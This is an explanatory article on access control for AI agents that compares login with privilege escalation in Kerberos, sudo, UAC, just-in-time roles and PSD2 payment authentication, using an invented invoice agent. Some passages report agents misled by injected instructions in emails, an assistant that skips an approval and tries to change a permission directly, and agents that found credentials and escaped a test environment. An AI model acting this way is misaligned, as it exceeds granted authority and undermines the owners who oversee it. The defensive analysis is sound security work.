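# Separating fast authentication from slow progressive authorisation in AI agent access control

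## What authentication and authorisation each settle, and why they move at different speeds

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with a system's data and functions. It involves two decisions. Authentication establishes which person, program or agent is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that requester may perform a given action on a given resource. A bank's website authenticates a customer when she signs in, then checks her authorisation each time she tries to open a statement or move money. The bank can still refuse a transfer after she has signed in.

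An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling software tools, such as a mailbox or a payment service, and using each result to choose the next call. An agent can authenticate itself in milliseconds, but proving its identity doesn't establish whether it should pay a supplier, delete a customer's records or change somebody's permissions. Under one design principle, proof of identity therefore grants only a small starting authority, and each increase requires its own evidence.

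### The terms

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", so the word covers programs as well as people. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines describes the proof more narrowly, as showing possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or cryptographic key that the service has already linked to an account. A program can do this by challenge and response, in which the service sends a value it has never used before, the program combines that value with its secret key, and the service checks the result. This is fast because no person takes part. A successful check shows that the connected program controls the agent's key, but not what the program will do next.

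NIST defines authorisation more loosely, as both the privileges that a user or program holds and the act of granting them. Here, authorisation means the decision about an action on a resource, and authority means the full set of actions open to a requester at a given moment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) also distinguishes authority from the availability of a tool. An agent's software may include a function for sending payments even though the agent has no authority to send one.

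Web services commonly carry authority in an access token, a short-lived credential that a program presents with each request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out the standard arrangement so that people would not have to give their passwords to other companies' applications. An application with a user's password could reach everything the user could, and the user could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application too. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on another site. She signs in at an authorisation server, which authenticates her, records her consent and issues an access token to the printing service. The printing service presents the token to the resource server, which holds the photos. The resource server checks the token and sends the photos, so the printing service gets them without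 receiving her password.

Each token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as files:write. A token that only has a scope for reading photos cannot be used to delete them.

Delegation, which is what the woman did, is a user's grant of part of their own authority to another party, here an agent. It is easy to forget that the grant is only partial, because people delegate to agents in ordinary language. Somebody who types "sort out this month's invoices" has stated a goal and left the agent to infer the actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that scopes do little to show which actions the user meant to allow. A scope called email.send does not specify the recipient, the subject or the task.

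### The invoice agent

The following example and its figures are invented. A small firm runs an agent that processes supplier invoices. It reads incoming email, matches each invoice to a purchase order, updates the firm's books and pays what is due. On a typical day it makes 400 tool calls.

| Kind of call | Calls a day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, such as opening an invoice or a purchase order | 360 | 90% |
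| Internal edits, such as assigning an invoice to a budget line | 30 | 7.5% |
| Payments of up to €1,000 to known suppliers | 8 | 2% |
| Payments that are larger or go to a new supplier | 2 | 0.5% |

These figures describe what the agent usually does, but its authority may be far wider. If the firm gave the agent the bookkeeper's login, the agent could also add suppliers, change their bank details and empty the account, even if it has never tried.

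Under the principle, signing in might grant read access and little else. Anything more would require further evidence, such as a fresh sign-in by the user, a wider permission, the owner's approval of one exact payment, or a record of good conduct. Surapani and colleagues propose a similar split to solve a practical problem. An agent needs some credential before it can ask for any other, and if that first credential is powerful, anyone who steals it gains the same power. Their design uses the first credential only to prove which program is running. It issues authority to act separately, after checking the user, the policy and the requested call.

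NIST's ten design tenets for agent identity, published in October 2026, take the same approach. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with more human involvement as the stakes rise. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten tenets, so they are best read as a target.

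An agent needs some authority at the start because it often discovers what a task requires only by looking around. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the initial grant to support useful discovery while limiting the actions that can follow. The invoice agent, for example, has to open an invoice before anyone can say whether paying it needs approval.

### What is slow about authorisation

A single authorisation check can be fast. When the invoice agent tries to open a purchase order, software compares the request with stored rules and returns a decision, possibly in milliseconds. NIST describes the decision to grant access as "typically automated". Widening the agent's authority is slow because someone or something must first produce the evidence to support it.

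Suppose an invoice for €4,000 arrives at noon from a supplier the firm has never paid. The check finds almost at once that the agent isn't authorised to make the payment, which then waits until the owner returns from lunch and reviews it. If the rule required a fresh sign-in instead, the payment would wait until the user reached a keyboard. If the rule widened the agent's authority based on good conduct, the wait would be even longer, perhaps weeks, because a record takes time to build.

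The delay has no value in itself. If nobody is watching during a ten-minute wait, the wait produces no evidence, and a wrong payment is still wrong when it ends. Withdrawing authority should not be slow either. FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* counts how quickly an agency can revoke an agent's authority among the critical questions.

"Fast" and "slow" are descriptive labels here, and a builder is unlikely to find them in a specification. NIST's glossary has no entry for "fast authentication" or "progressive authorisation". The "Fast" in FIDO (Fast Identity Online), a standards body working on authenticators, is only part of its name. The nearest established terms are least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs, and just-in-time provisioning, which means issuing access when an action requires it.

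Cloud Security Alliance's *Rethinking Authorization for the Age of Agentic AI* comes closest to measuring how long authorisation takes. It proposes a metric, MTU, for the time needed to interpret an agent's intent, plan, tools and data flows well enough to authorise it safely. This is one organisation's proposal, and the delay it would measure comes from understanding the agent. But an owner approving a €4,000 payment needs to know whether the firm owes the money, and she can establish that without understanding the agent's plan.

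### Why the gap matters more for agents

Human users have the same problem in a milder form. NIST's glossary describes a bank customer who, while signed in, clicks a malicious link in an email and unintentionally authorises a large transfer on a vulnerable site. Her authentication was sound. Older systems have long separated login from privilege for reasons like this, and Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that no individual principle in their review is new. Agents widen the gap between authentication and authorisation and create more opportunities for harm.

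One reason is that agents work unattended for long stretches. A service can ask a person to authenticate again to confirm that she is still present and still means to be signed in. When an agent runs overnight, repeating the challenge and response shows only that the agent still holds its key. Circumstances change in the meantime. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that carries on after a changed contact or a withdrawn approval has invalidated a message it queued.

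Agents also act quickly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that their speed and scale can far surpass those of people, and that an agent with broad access may try unexpected routes to its goal and delete entire datasets on the way. The post cites no particular case. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* contrasts the quarterly reviews that many firms use to trim employees' access with the real-time enforcement that short-lived agents need. Cloudflare is a vendor with an interest in this conclusion, but call volume supports it, since an invoice agent working five days a week makes about 26,000 calls between quarterly reviews.

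Agents can also be misled by the text they read. The invoice agent's job is to open documents from outsiders, and a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent has good reason to read an inbox, but an attacker can put instructions in the body of a message. Zhou and Zhang rightly distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source entitled to grant authority. An invoice can supply the amount due but not permission to pay, even if it claims that the owner has already agreed. An agent that paid because of that claim would be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its privileges for the wrong party.

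Better credentials do not help much here. Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, recommends short-lived credentials and proxies that keep secrets away from the agent, but says neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access.

An AI agent can overstep its authority without an attacker being involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an office assistant that his team had built to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request within seconds and tried to change the permission directly. This is one anecdote from one team, but no amount of identity checking would have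 caught the failure, because both the user and the agent were genuine.

Finally, an agent's behaviour can change while its key stays the same, so the challenge and response succeeds both before and after the change. An agent's judgement may change overnight if its supplier swaps the underlying model, whereas an employee's rarely does. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments, or whose tools acquire new descriptions, so that its reach grows without anyone deploying new code. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a related problem that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, calls "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities evolve while its levels of trust and authorisation stay the same.

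### If login alone permits all 400 calls

Part of the trouble is that on most days the agent signs in, makes its 400 calls and pays ten invoices without anything going wrong, so the firm concludes that the arrangement works.

Suppose an email that appears to come from a known supplier gives new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record and pays three invoices of €900 each to the new account. The payments look routine because each is under €1,000 and goes to a familiar name. The damaging step was changing the bank details, which is not part of the agent's usual day, but login permitted it along with everything else. Login also doesn't limit the size or number of payments. Eight routine payments of up to €1,000 each total at most €8,000 a day, but only if something enforces both limits. The two unusual payments are limited only by the bank balance.

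Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a very similar failure. A procurement agent runs on an existing account with broad permissions, places orders beyond its delegated authority and changes supplier bank details during a data "fix", which the finance system approves automatically. His incident is hypothetical too, so the two stories show how the failure could happen, not how often it does. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a real case of valid credentials being misused. According to Biometric Update's account of the Kantara discussion, OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials during cybersecurity evaluations, shared access information and exploited vulnerabilities to reach systems outside their test environment. That attack combined several failures, and giving those credentials less authority at the start would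 have addressed only some of them.

Asking the owner to approve all 400 calls would be no better. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take her three hours and twenty minutes a day, and NIST warns that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading.

A reviewer can quickly test whether a system separates authentication from authorisation. The reviewer gives the invoice agent its valid credential and no other evidence, then has it attempt a €5,000 payment to a supplier the firm has never used. The payment service should refuse, and the balance should not change. The owner then approves that payment, and the agent tries again with the same sign-in. If both attempts succeed, the login alone was enough to authorise the payment.

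## How conventional systems keep login apart from privilege

Designers of shared computers were separating login from privilege half a century ago. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes an airline booking system in which a human reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for any passenger whose name he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his flights. Both are legitimate users, but the airline may want to withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

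The paper offers eight design principles, three of which explain most of what later systems do. Least privilege, which gives each program and user only the privileges the job needs, mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. How much privilege an agent needs depends on how its job is defined. The invoice agent needs payment authority all day if its job is "accounts payable", but needs none if its job at this moment is to match one invoice to one purchase order.

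Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. The firm's payment service has to check each payment when it arrives, and can't rely on the agent having signed in that morning. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend scepticism about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because that result goes out of date when somebody's authority changes. Kerberos, sudo and their successors all keep something from an earlier check, and several of their weaknesses come from this.

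Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle applies to computers. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The invoice agent's credential could be one key and the owner's approval the other. This works only while the agent can't get both. If the bank emails one-time codes to the inbox where the agent reads invoices, the agent has both keys.

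The paper's principle of fail-safe defaults supports starting with little authority. A system should deny access unless specified conditions permit it. If the designer forgets a permission, the system wrongly refuses a user, who soon complains. In a system that allows access by default, a forgotten prohibition lets the access through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Saltzer and Schroeder also show that a list of permissions can understate what a user can do. To tell whether a user, O'Hara, could ever read file X, a reviewer has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the file's access list, and whether he can change who may change that list. The bank-details fraud on the invoice agent exploited this kind of gap, because the agent could change which account a known supplier's name pointed to.

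In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder call the extra step before a sensitive action a "prescript", a rule that somebody must follow before gaining access. It creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access is necessary. The idea caught on, though the word didn't. Saltzer and Schroeder regard their principles as warnings, so a design that violates one deserves a careful review but may still be sound. The five systems that follow seem best read in the same way, since each bends a principle for convenience. The same four questions apply to each system: what login gives, what raises privilege, how long the higher privilege lasts, and what ends it.

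### Kerberos

Kerberos is a protocol for proving identity across a network. MIT developed it in the 1980s, and company networks that run Windows still use it. A user types her password once, usually at the start of the day. Her computer derives a key from the password, encrypts the current time with it and sends the result to a central server, the key distribution centre. The centre has a copy of the key, so it can check the message. It then returns a ticket that her computer can use to request other tickets.

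When she wants to use a file server, her computer sends that ticket to the centre, which returns a second ticket encrypted with a key that only the centre and the file server hold. The file server decrypts the ticket and reads her name. Her password never crosses the network, and she doesn't have to type it again.

Logging in through Kerberos lets a user prove her identity to every service on the network, but gives her no right to use any of them. Under RFC 4120, the protocol's 2005 specification, Kerberos does not provide authorisation by itself, and a service should not treat a valid ticket as permission. A file server, for example, checks its own list to decide whether she may open the payroll folder.

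Kerberos has no general way to raise privilege because it doesn't grant any, but it does have an early form of step-up authentication. The key distribution centre marks a ticket as "initial" only if it issued the ticket directly on proof of the user's key, rather than on the basis of an earlier ticket. A password-changing service can require this mark, so that somebody who sits down at an unlocked computer can't change the owner's password, although they can still open the owner's files.

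By default, a ticket lasts ten hours in Microsoft's Active Directory, where it can be renewed for up to seven days, and one day in MIT's own software. It ends when it expires or when the user's computer deletes it. The file server normally checks a ticket without contacting the centre. This keeps the system fast, but a ticket issued at nine may still work at eleven even if an administrator disabled the account at ten. On Windows networks the ticket also lists the user's groups. If the firm removes a user from the payroll group, her existing ticket still lists her as a member, which is the stale result that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind.

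### sudo

On Unix and Linux computers, one account called root can read or change anything. Logging in gives an ordinary user access only to her own files and programs. To run a command with another account's authority, usually root's, she uses the sudo program by typing "sudo" in front of the command.

The program then checks a rule file, which the machine's administrator maintains, to see whether this user may run this command. It also prompts for the user's own password, not root's. The password adds no authority, since the rule file already contains the permission. It only shows that the person at the keyboard is probably the account's owner and not a colleague who found the screen unlocked.

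Root's authority lasts only until the command finishes, which may take a fraction of a second, but sudo remembers the password check for longer. According to sudo's manual page, *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, a user who has just authenticated can run sudo again without a password for five minutes, unless an administrator has changed the setting. Arch Linux's *sudoers_timestamp(5)* (2023) gives the same default, but Debian's *sudoers_timestamp(5)* gives 15 minutes, so a reviewer needs to check the setting on the machine itself. A value of zero makes sudo prompt every time, and a negative value means the remembered check never expires, as ATO Pathways' *Sudo* explains.

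Each successful use of sudo restarts its five-minute password timeout, so a script that calls sudo every four minutes can run all day on a single password entry. By default, sudo keeps a separate record for each terminal, so typing the password in one window doesn't unlock another. This gives little protection against an AI coding agent whose commands run in the same terminal as the user's. If the user types her password to install a program and then starts the agent, the agent can act as root for the next few minutes, even though nobody decided that it should.

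The elevated privileges end when the command exits, and the remembered check ends when it times out or the user cancels it with "sudo -k". Neither limit helps much if the command is a shell, a program for running other commands, because a root shell stays open until somebody closes it. Some text editors can also start a shell, so an administrator who lets a user edit one file as root may have given her control of the whole machine. The administrator would have discovered this by asking O'Hara's questions.

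### User Account Control

Many people used to run Windows from an administrator account, so any program they opened could alter the whole computer. Microsoft introduced User Account Control with Windows Vista to change this without requiring two accounts per person.

When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two tokens. A Windows token records a user's groups and privileges, and the operating system attaches one to each running program. It differs from the access tokens that programs send to web services. One of the administrator's tokens contains her full privileges, and the other omits most of them. Windows starts her desktop with the reduced token, and the programs she opens inherit it.

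Login therefore gives an administrator roughly the authority of an ordinary user, with the full token in reserve. When a program needs more authority, Windows displays a prompt. By default an administrator only has to click "Yes", while an ordinary user must supply an administrator's credentials. Windows shows the prompt on a separate screen that ordinary programs cannot reach, so that malicious software can't click the button. The administrator's click is evidence that somebody is at the computer, but it doesn't identify that person.

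The raised authority lasts until the program closes, with no time limit. If an administrator opens a command window with her full token on Friday and leaves it open, the window still has full privileges on Monday, and so does anything she starts from it. The prompt identifies the program and its publisher but not what the program will do, so with one click she approves everything it might attempt before it closes.

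Windows lets some of its own components use the full token without a prompt, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to abuse them. Microsoft does not classify User Account Control as a security boundary, so it does not promise to fix every bypass. It is best understood as a better default, which is useful because most programs never need the full token.

### Just-in-time administrator roles

Large organisations have a version of the same problem across whole networks. An administrator who resets passwords twice a week may hold the power to do so at all times, and a thief who steals her credentials gets that power too. Just-in-time systems replace this standing authority with a right to request the power when she needs it.

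Microsoft's version is Privileged Identity Management, part of its Entra identity service. An organisation makes an administrator "eligible" for a role without making the role active. When she signs in, she has only her everyday authority. To use the role, she must activate it, and the organisation can require multi-factor authentication (proof from two different categories, such as a password and a phone), a written reason, a support ticket number or another person's approval. An approver has 24 hours to respond before the request lapses.

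Requiring an approver is a fairly pure form of separation of privilege, because the administrator and the approver must both act before access is granted. Requiring only a written reason is much weaker, because the software records the reason but does not compare it with what the administrator then does. The record is mostly useful for later review.

An activated role lasts for up to eight hours by default, though the organisation can set the maximum anywhere from one to 24 hours and the administrator can give the role up early. This is a large improvement on permanent access, but the administrator can use the role for any task it permits while it is active. Someone who activates a role to reset one colleague's password can reset hundreds before the day is over. If the invoice agent activated an eight-hour payment role each morning, its access would be hard to distinguish from standing authority.

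An earlier check can also satisfy the multi-factor requirement. According to Microsoft's documentation, a user may see no new prompt if she completed multi-factor authentication earlier in the session. An activation at 4 p.m. may therefore depend on a check from 9 a.m. An organisation that wants fresh proof for each activation has to configure that separately.

### Strong customer authentication and dynamic linking

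European payment law goes further than any of these systems by tying the extra proof to a single transaction. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication when a customer views an account online, starts an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The bank must check at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, something she has and something she is. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, contains the details.

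Login lets the customer see her account, but it doesn't by itself allow a payment to a new supplier. Under the regulation, the bank must end her access after five minutes without activity and block her, at least temporarily, after no more than five failed attempts in a row. The bank may skip the second authentication element for viewing a balance or the last 90 days of transactions if it has applied strong authentication within the past 180 days.

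For remote payments, the regulation also requires dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The code the bank accepts must correspond to the details the payer agreed to, and any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

The regulation does not prescribe an algorithm, but a common design is easy to follow. The owner's phone holds a secret key, k, that her bank also knows. When the firm submits the €4,000 payment, the bank sends the amount, the payee and a one-time number, n, to her phone. The phone displays the amount and payee, and she confirms with her fingerprint. The phone then computes

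code = MAC(k, amount, payee, n)

where MAC is a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The bank performs the same calculation on the payment it is about to make and compares the results. If malicious software has changed €4,000 to €9,000, or has substituted another account number, the two codes differ and the bank refuses the payment. The one-time number prevents anybody from using the code again for an identical payment tomorrow.

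The extra authority therefore covers only one payment, and it ends when the bank accepts the code, the code expires or any of the linked details change. With sudo, by contrast, later commands can use the extra authority for five minutes.

Firms often pay suppliers in batches, and the regulation allows one code to cover a batch if the code is specific to the total amount and to the specified payees. But if a batch contains €900 for one supplier and €100 for another, a code tied only to the total and the two names would still match after somebody swapped the amounts. A bank can prevent this by including each supplier's amount in the calculation of the code.

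A bank may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, but only until the exempted payments reach €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which limit the bank applies. It may also skip it for payments to trusted beneficiaries that the customer has listed using strong authentication, and for companies that use dedicated corporate payment systems, if the national authority is satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. The last exemption matters for the invoice agent because a firm that connects its accounting software to such a system may not be legally required to have a person respond to each payment. The firm would then have to rely on its own controls.

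Dynamic linking protects the payment details that the owner saw, but it doesn't check whether they are correct. If the owner reads a forged invoice, sees the same forged account number on her phone and confirms it, the code is valid and the money goes to the fraudster. Dynamic linking also doesn't protect an owner who confirms without reading, a habit that frequent prompts encourage.

### How long a login should count

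The US *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) treat the age of a login separately from its strength. They define three authentication assurance levels, which measure confidence that the person signing in controls the account's authenticators. Level 1 accepts a single factor, such as a password. Level 2 requires two different factors. Level 3 also requires two, and one must use a phishing-resistant cryptographic key that nobody can export from the device holding it.

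Each level has time limits after which the user must authenticate again. The overall limit runs from the last full authentication, regardless of activity, while the idle limit runs from the user's last activity. In the guidelines, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Level | Overall limit | Idle limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service shall set one, and it should be no more than 30 days | Optional |
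| 2 | The service shall set one, and it should be no more than 24 hours | Should be no more than 1 hour |
| 3 | Shall be no more than 12 hours | Should be no more than 15 minutes |

The 12-hour limit at level 3 is the only mandatory one in the table. A service could set a 36-hour limit at level 2 and still conform, though it would be ignoring a recommendation. People who quote these limits often miss this distinction, and the document's own summary table obscures it by labelling all the limits "recommended", including the 12 hours. The main text governs because that table is only a summary. Temoshok and colleagues also allow longer limits where stronger technology protects the session, such as a secret bound to one device, but they don't explain how this fits with the 12-hour requirement.

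When a session reaches either limit, the service must end it. At level 2, a user who has only been idle can resume with just a password or a fingerprint, as long as her software still holds the session's secret. At level 3, she must repeat the full process. A service can also use step-up authentication to move a session to a higher level, and OAuth has its own protocol for this.

Even at level 3, the limits only confirm that a user hasn't walked away without logging out, and don't determine what she may do. Temoshok and colleagues forbid a service from treating an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may remain valid long after she has left.

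A new login also doesn't always mean that the user has just authenticated. Many companies use one service to sign employees in and separate services for email, accounting and so on. When the accounting service's session expires, it may send the user back to the sign-in service. If her session there is still open, the sign-in service may confirm her identity immediately, without her typing anything. The sign-in service can report when she last authenticated, but the accounting service has to check that time.

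Temoshok and colleagues argue against asking for credentials continually, because people find the prompts so annoying that they look for workarounds, such as storing the secret that activates an authenticator. A stored secret makes it hard to tell whether or when anybody meant to authenticate.

### Progressive authentication on phones

Researchers have also tried to reduce prompts by continuously measuring confidence in the user. *Progressive Authentication* (Riva, Qin and colleagues, 2012) addressed the choice phone users faced between leaving the phone unlocked, which put their data at risk, and typing a PIN every time they picked it up. Its prototype estimated how likely it was that the owner was holding the phone by combining several signals, including her face and voice, whether the phone had stayed in her possession, and whether it was near another device she used.

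Applications then required different levels of confidence. *Progressive Authentication on Mobile Devices* (Fritchen, 2015), a student's summary of the work, describes three. Public applications needed no authentication, private ones needed medium confidence, and confidential ones needed high confidence, which usually meant a PIN. A weather application might be public, while text messages would need more confidence.

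Nine people took part in the laboratory study. The researchers first collected sensor data and trained the model. The participants then followed a script of ordinary phone tasks, and attackers tried to use the phone when it was out of the owner's hands. Riva and colleagues report that the system cut required authentications by 42 per cent. In Fritchen's account, the average number of PIN entries fell from 19.2 to 11.2, and no attacker got in with or without the system.

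The saving came entirely from public and private applications, because confidential ones still required just as many PINs. For private applications the researchers could make the system stricter or more permissive. Fritchen gives the error rates at both ends:

| Setting | Wrongly asked the owner to authenticate | Wrongly accepted the user |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 57.7% | 3.3% |
| Most permissive | 34.4% | 16.1% |

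Fritchen's conclusion that convenience improved with no loss of security is too generous, given a sample of nine and a false acceptance rate that rose fivefold as the prompts became rarer. Riva and colleagues claim only "acceptable security guarantees" and aim the system at people who would otherwise use no lock, for whom even an imperfect check is an improvement. *Implicit Smartphone User Authentication with Sensors and Contextual Machine Learning* (2017) also criticises the small sample, as well as the prototype's use of sensors that require the user's permission.

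A later project, *An Implementation and Evaluation of Progressive Authentication Using Multiple Level Pattern Locks* (2018), dropped the sensors and gave the phone several unlock patterns for different levels of access. Its survey found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' ratings of usability and security. Neither project became the standard way to unlock a phone, and both are mainly of historical interest here.

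Despite the similar name, progressive authentication addresses a different problem from progressive authorisation. More evidence about identity was useful on the phone because someone other than its owner might have been holding it. More evidence of the invoice agent's identity would not help anyone decide whether the firm owes a supplier €4,000.

### The person these systems expect

The five systems differ mainly in how long they rely on an earlier decision. *Context-aware Authorization in Highly Dynamic Environments* (Tigli, Lavirotte and colleagues, 2011) describes three types of authorisation that can be used to sort them. Under static authorisation, a decision made at login holds until the user logs off. Under quasi-static authorisation, a decision holds for a fixed period, called a lease, and then the system checks again. Under dynamic authorisation, the system reassesses the decision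 whenever relevant circumstances change.

Kerberos tickets, sudo's cached authentication and just-in-time roles are all leases, since each expires after a set time. User Account Control is closer to static authorisation, although its approval lasts until the program closes rather than until the user logs out. Dynamic linking is the strictest of the five because each approval covers one set of payment details and can be used only once.

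| System | What login gives | What raises privilege | How long the rise lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberos | Proof of identity to any service on the network | Nothing in the protocol, since each service decides access | Not applicable, but tickets last 10 hours by default in Active Directory | Expiry or deletion of the ticket |
| sudo | An ordinary account | A matching rule and the user's password | Until the command finishes, with the password check remembered for 5 minutes by default | The command exits, and the remembered check expires or the user cancels it |
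| User Account Control | A reduced token, even for administrators | A click, or an administrator's credentials | As long as the program runs | The program closes |
| Privileged Identity Management | Everyday authority and eligibility for a role | Activation, with whatever proof or approval the organisation requires | Up to 8 hours by default | Expiry or early deactivation |
| Strong customer authentication | A view of the account | A code tied to the amount and payee | One payment | Use, expiry, or a change to the amount or payee |

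For small devices, Tigli and colleagues reject shortening the lease until the system checks everything afresh, which they consider very inefficient. They prefer a system that receives a notice when the user's circumstances change and then withdraws her access. This works if the system can observe the relevant circumstances. In their smart-home example, a sensor can detect that somebody has left the room, but no sensor can detect that an agent has just read a forged invoice and accepted it as genuine.

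Apart from the basic Kerberos exchange, these methods of raising privilege all assume that a person is present to respond. She types a password for sudo, clicks a button on Windows, explains why she needs a role, or checks a payment amount on her phone. Her response is useful because she knows things the computer doesn't, such as whether she started the program or has heard of the supplier. When an agent works alone, either nobody answers the prompt or the agent answers it itself.

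If nobody responds to the prompt, the work stops. The easiest fix is to remove the prompt, which each system allows. An administrator can configure sudo to skip the password, set Windows to elevate programs silently, or assign a role permanently instead of making someone eligible for it. The agent can then run all night without interruption, but authority that was raised only when needed is standing authority again.

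If the agent responds, the result may be worse, because the log shows a successful check and a sensible explanation even though no person has considered the action. A program can enter a stored password as easily as a person can, and it can compute a one-time code if somebody has given it the secret. A language model can also write a persuasive reason for activating an administrator role.

The time limits fail less noticeably. If the invoice agent spreads its 400 calls evenly over 24 hours, it makes one every 3.6 minutes. A service that counts those calls as activity will never reach the 15-minute idle limit at level 3, or even the five-minute limit for a bank account. Temoshok and colleagues define the idle limit by the user's own activity, so the agent's calls shouldn't count. But if the agent signs in as the bookkeeper, the service can't tell which of them is active.

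Firms have run unattended programs such as nightly backups and payroll jobs for decades, usually on service accounts with standing authority. Kerberos lets such a program authenticate with a key stored in a file. That arrangement was tolerable because a programmer fixed the sequence of actions in advance and a colleague could review it. Nobody can review the invoice agent's sequence beforehand, because the agent chooses each call after reading the result of the last one.

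Payment authentication works better after this change than the other systems do. A sudo prompt appears on the computer where the agent is running, within the agent's reach, but the bank's prompt appears on the owner's phone. She can approve a €4,000 payment while away from the computer, and the agent can't approve it for her unless it has access to the phone. She still has to be awake and willing to read the screen, so a payment that comes up while she is asleep has to wait.

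## Identifying an agent and limiting what it may do at first

An agent must sign in under some identity, even while its owner is asleep. The invoice agent can use the bookkeeper's own session, a service account shared with other programs, or its own identity with a delegation from the bookkeeper. The choice affects what the firm can learn from its logs afterwards and how much damage a mistake can do.

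### Using the bookkeeper's session

The easiest option is to give the agent the bookkeeper's password, or to run it under her account on her own computer. The accounting service then records her name against everything the agent does. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details at 3 a.m., the log records the change as hers, and she cannot prove otherwise. A dishonest bookkeeper could also make the change herself and blame the agent. The log therefore lacks non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it later. NIST considers this lack especially serious for financial transactions and shared health information.

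Either way, the firm again has the problem that OAuth was meant to solve. The agent can reach everything she can, and the firm can't revoke its access without also revoking hers.

An agent can end up with her credentials even if its builder never planned it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask its user for missing information during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to ask for a password and impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

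### Sharing a service account

Suppose the firm has an account called "finance-service" for its payroll job and its nightly backup, and now lets the invoice agent use it too. A log entry under that name could refer to any of the three programs. The account also needs every permission that any of them needs, so the invoice agent gets the payroll job's permission to alter salaries.

Programs often sign in to such accounts with an API key, a fixed secret that they send with each request. NIST explains that the key doesn't prove who is calling, because anyone who obtains it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If somebody steals this key, the firm has to replace it in all three programs.

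Giving the agent its own service account fixes part of this. The log now identifies the agent, and the account doesn't need payroll permissions. But if the agent works for both the bookkeeper and the owner, an entry reading "invoice-agent opened the Q3 contract" doesn't show which of them the agent was working for, or whether that person was allowed to see the contract.

### A token for the user and the agent

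Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, distinguish impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the service can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the service knows that it is acting for her. To get a delegation token, the invoice agent goes through these steps:

1. The bookkeeper signs in and the authorisation server issues a token about her. An optional entry called may_act can specify that the invoice agent is allowed to act for her.
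2. The agent authenticates with its own key and obtains a token about itself.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server, hers as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and specifies the service and scopes it wants.
4. The authorisation server validates both tokens, applies its policy, which can include checking may_act, and issues a new token.

The decoded contents of the new token might look like this. The values are invented, and the format follows the standard.

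```
{
  "iss": "firm-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "accounts-service",
  "exp": 1791365400,
  "sub": "bookkeeper",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices:read orders:read"
}
```

The "iss" entry identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:30 UTC on 7 October 2026. "sub" is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. The accounting service can log both names and treat them differently, for example by letting the bookkeeper edit suppliers herself but not letting the agent do it for her.

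The same exchange produces an impersonation token if the agent sends only the bookkeeper's token, because the server then has no second party to include. Even when the agent sends both tokens, Jones and colleagues let the authorisation server's policy determine whether the new token identifies the agent. A reviewer should therefore decode a real token to look for the "act" entry, and should check that the server authenticates whoever asks for an exchange. Otherwise, a thief with one stolen token can trade it for others.

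Identifying an agent does not reduce its authority. In Jones and colleagues' delegation example, the new token has the same scopes as the user's original token and lasts an hour. They suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but the standard doesn't enforce either.

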